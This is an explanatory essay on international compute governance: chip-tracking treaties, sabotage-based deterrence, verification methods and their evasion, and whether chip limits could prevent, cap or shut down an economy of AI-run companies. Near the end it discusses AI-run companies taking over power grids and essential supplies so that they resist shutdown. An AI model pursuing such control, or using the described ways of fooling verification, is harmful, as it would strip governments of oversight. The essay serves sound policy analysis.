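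The two governments would track 98.5% of chips by keeping them in audited data centres called "whitesites", but the untracked 1.5% could still matter. By ChinaTalk's illustrative figures, Chinese companies had perhaps 3.6 million H100 equivalents in large clusters in late 2026, and 1.5% of that is 54,000. Gathered in one place, those chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about five hours, but they would draw around 100 MW, which is hard to hide. A cheat would do better to scatter them and use them to run existing models.

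Plan A would require AI research to be public, to prevent companies from hiding dangerous discoveries. Each side's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a government that broke the agreement would risk losing the chips it hoped to race with. Other states would face restrictions on their chip supply, but Buteau suggests in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that some of them might catch up.

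Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy needs. He reports that the individual authors give Plan A between a 3% and a 15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 2% to 8% that the two countries sign and that the agreement is still working well a decade later. Still, an agreement with an even chance of lasting ten years would be valuable to anyone who thinks alignment needs about that long.

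### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that requires no agreement between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

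Under this strategy, each state watches its rivals with its own intelligence services and decides for itself when they have gone too far. No state has to join, but one that refuses is a target. There is no common count of chips or operations. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, which would require some control over chips.

This deals with refusal more directly than a treaty does, but it is much better suited to a single large project than to an economy. A project to build superintelligence might depend on a few enormous data centres, while AI-run companies could spread their work over hundreds, so bombing one centre would achieve little. The companies would also grow gradually, and a rival might never find the right moment for the kind of attack that Katzke and Futerman describe. Hendrycks and colleagues even advise states to strengthen their own economies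 with AI, which is how an economy of AI-run companies would begin.

The MIRI draft also ultimately relies on force against a state that won't stop, but it specifies in advance what would justify an attack and when the attack must end. A state can more easily stay below a limit of 10²⁴ operations than avoid doing what a rival privately considers an aggressive bid.

### Finding the chips

Both agreements depend on knowing where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings of six of these methods, with ways an owner might cheat.

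| Method | What it checks | Maturity | Effectiveness | How an owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export papers | Who received the chips | Relatively established | Low | Forged papers, shell companies |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Established | High | Dummy servers, false labels |
| Video inspection | The same, from a distance | Relatively established | Medium | Faked video |
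| Random recall | Whether a particular chip is still in the country | New | High | Replicas, swapped serial numbers |
| Reply times | Roughly where a working chip is | New | High | Faster lines, a compromised server |
| Audits of cloud providers | How much computing each customer gets | New | Medium | Front companies as customers |

These ratings are for enforcing export controls, mostly against smugglers. A government hiding its own chips would have far more money than smugglers do and could obstruct the inspectors.

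The first requirement is a register of who owns which chips, and the United States doesn't yet have one. Its export records show how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many are at a given site today. An inspector who doesn't know how many chips should be there can notice only large discrepancies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in.

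Inspectors can be fooled, though. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly filled a site with dummy servers carrying the maker's labels and serial numbers, in place of the machines they had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify staff identities and check that the machines work.

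A random recall lets the regulator check chips without sending out inspectors. The regulator picks serial numbers from the register and gives the owners a day or two to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Suppose 1% of a country's registered chips have secretly left it. If the regulator recalls 300 at random, the chance that none of the missing chips is among them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it has a 95% chance of discovering that chips are missing. The sample needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has, so the test is inexpensive even for millions of chips.

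The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Beijing is some 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from Beijing to a server in Singapore takes at least 45 milliseconds, and a chip that answers in five milliseconds can't be in Beijing. A slow answer proves much less, because the owner could have delayed it or the signal could have taken a roundabout route. The method would cost less than $1 million to develop and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run, but it can't locate a chip that is in a crate or switched off.

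American law is moving towards location checks on chips. A House committee passed the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that didn't require companies to build location trackers or remote shut-off into chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The chip industry's lobby group had called tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

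In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The same week, Nvidia said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the committee's version gave the department up to a year to act. That version also described inspections only as "periodic", though an owner who knows the date of an inspection can move the evidence.

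### Power, satellites and the work inside

Scher and colleagues think satellites, power records and public reports would reveal any site with 100,000 H100 chips, even without a register, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips would draw 200 MW and need a power supply like a town's, while a site with 100 would draw 0.2 MW and could pass for an ordinary business.

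A satellite can show that a building uses a lot of power, but not whether the chips inside are training a model or running one. An inspector could ask the operator for a register of its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an operator could probably fake a register with only general entries. A detailed register would include the training data and copies of the model saved during training, and an inspector could repeat part of the training to see whether it gave the same result. This would be much stronger evidence, but it would expose the developer's most valuable secrets.

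Another method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. With the techniques of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster for training than for inference. Slow connections would therefore let an owner run a finished model but make it impractical to train a large one.

The chips might eventually report on their own work, without a foreign inspector in the building. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and say they know of little progress since then. Plan A allows one to two years for its verification technology. It also assumes that untrackable computing will become feasible in about ten years, so each year of delay would use up part of that time.

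In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) is fairly optimistic about verification in data centres, even on pessimistic assumptions about politics and technology. He expects more trouble with AI in mobile devices, especially weapons. An economy with many robots would have a similar problem, because each robot could carry some of its own computing. He also says that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to national security. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. A government could start this work before deciding whether it wanted a halt.

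### The chips already installed

Like the export controls, a ban on new chips would leave the existing ones running. If 10% of them failed each year, 59% would still work after five years (0.9⁵) and 35% after ten. Losses could be smaller. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, 98% would last five years. However, the fleet was small and fairly new, and older chips may fail more often.

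Owners usually retire chips well before they break, because better ones have made them uneconomic. If a halt on new supply kept owners from buying better chips, they would have good reason to keep the old ones running longer.

A ban on new chips does much more to limit growth. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise double every year. After two years, it would be four times its original size without a ban, but 0.81 times with a ban and 10% annual losses. Industry would then have about a fifth of the computing it had expected, even with almost no working chips switched off.

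The MIRI draft covers installed chips as well as new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A hidden cluster can do the same work however many chips exist elsewhere.

### Training limits and AI-run companies

An AI-run company that can buy or copy a model needs inference rather than training, and the MIRI draft treaty deliberately allows inference. Inspectors would make sure that a data centre trained nothing dangerous, but would let it keep running existing models for customers. If those models were good enough to manage factories and negotiate contracts, the companies could keep operating with the inspectors' approval.

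AI-run companies could also operate below the limit for declared clusters. If a model uses 50 billion of its weights to produce each token (a short piece of text) and needs two operations per weight, sixteen H100s working at 5% of their top speed could produce about 16,000 tokens a second. That is enough for some 300 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company with 300 agents working around the clock could therefore run on a cluster too small to declare, in a back room with the power supply of a few houses.

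On the same assumptions, an economy of 100 million agents would need more than 5 million H100s and over ten gigawatts of power. That is more chips than the large Chinese clusters held in late 2026. Splitting the chips into undeclared groups of 16 would take over 300,000 sites, each with its own chips to buy and repair. Governments could miss many small companies but would probably notice an economy of that size.

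Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, gave better results when it had more time, and so more computing, for each answer. Companies that want the best work from their AI managers may therefore need more chips than the example suggests, which helps a government that limits chips. But a company could get better work from an old model by running it for longer, so a ban on training would do less to hold back the company's abilities.

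Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have to control inference as well if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference or do much of the work of AI development. They don't know how difficult that would be. Monitoring would have to distinguish a program that drafts contracts for a human firm from one that drafts them for an AI-run company, even though the calculations on the chip could be identical.

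### Better algorithms and scattered training

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

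Running a model gets cheaper even faster. Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of Plan A, says in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of inference per token falls about fortyfold a year, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30%, so cheaper chips explain only a small part of the change. Competition also lowers prices by cutting profit margins, so the price of inference doesn't directly measure the computing it uses, but the figure suggests that a fixed stock of chips could support many more AI workers each year.

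The MIRI draft responds by proposing a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It says such a ban would normally be a bad idea, but argues that a limit on chips would fail without one. It estimates that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of. A handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be far harder to find. Plan A instead relies on public research, which makes secret breakthroughs less likely but would let any state or company use a published method that needed fewer chips.

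Developers could also train one model across many small sites. A hundred undeclared clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week, or two weeks if slow connections wasted half their time. The chips would cost around $50 million. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s in several countries, connected over the internet. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations. That is above the level at which MIRI's inspectors would have to approve it, but thousands of times less than the largest training runs of 2025.

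Training over the internet is therefore practical for small models but unproven for the largest. The MIRI draft treats separate sites as one cluster if they work together, and it bans research into methods that would let developers train outside monitored facilities. Anyone building an illegal network would still have to buy 1,600 chips and keep many people quiet, so investigators have a better chance of finding it than the technology alone suggests.

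### Preventing, capping or closing an AI-run economy

A limit on training can prevent an AI-run economy only if it takes effect before developers train models that could run one. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone could download many of them. The MIRI draft would leave these models in use. The draft said in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If Amodei is right that AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, the draft's reasoning implies a need for controls on inference.

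Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings that July, still describing it in the abstract as technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today". Even if that is true, the proposal might not prevent AI-run companies, which might need only somewhat better versions of current models. As of late 2026, it therefore looks doubtful that training limits alone could prevent such companies, and this becomes less likely with each generation of models.

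Chips are better suited to capping such an economy. Few firms make them, a register could track each new one, and the MIRI draft would let its council limit yearly production. Scott Alexander guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of chips by a few percent, which would hardly trouble most buyers. But a cap on chips would not cap the work they do. If inference became only three times as efficient each year, the work done by the same chips would double every seven or eight months. To hold the economy at a constant size, governments would have to remove two thirds of the working chips each year or slow research.

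Shutting down an existing AI-run economy would depend on the states that hold the chips. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. If both switched off all of it and data centres elsewhere had room for a tenth more work, the world total would fall by 89%. No other measure would cut AI-run production so much so quickly, since a registered data centre stops when somebody cuts its power. But if the remaining 11% tripled in efficiency each year, it could do all the original work in about two years, even with no new chips.

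Switching off whole data centres would also stop the hospitals, banks and human-run firms that used them. To close only the AI-run companies, a government would have to know which customers were run by AI. Audits of cloud providers could show how much computing each customer bought, but not whether people made its decisions. The government would need to compare those records with company registers, payrolls and inspections of the firms.

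A state would also need to control the means of shutting the chips down. If it still ran its power grid, it could close a data centre in minutes without the company's consent. If AI-run companies had taken over the grid, or people could no longer get food and medicine without them, ordering a shutdown could start the civil war in Critch's story. Remote shut-off built into the chips would reduce the need to send anyone to the site. Defence ministries would be reluctant to accept it, because an enemy who obtained the codes could disable the chips their own forces relied on.
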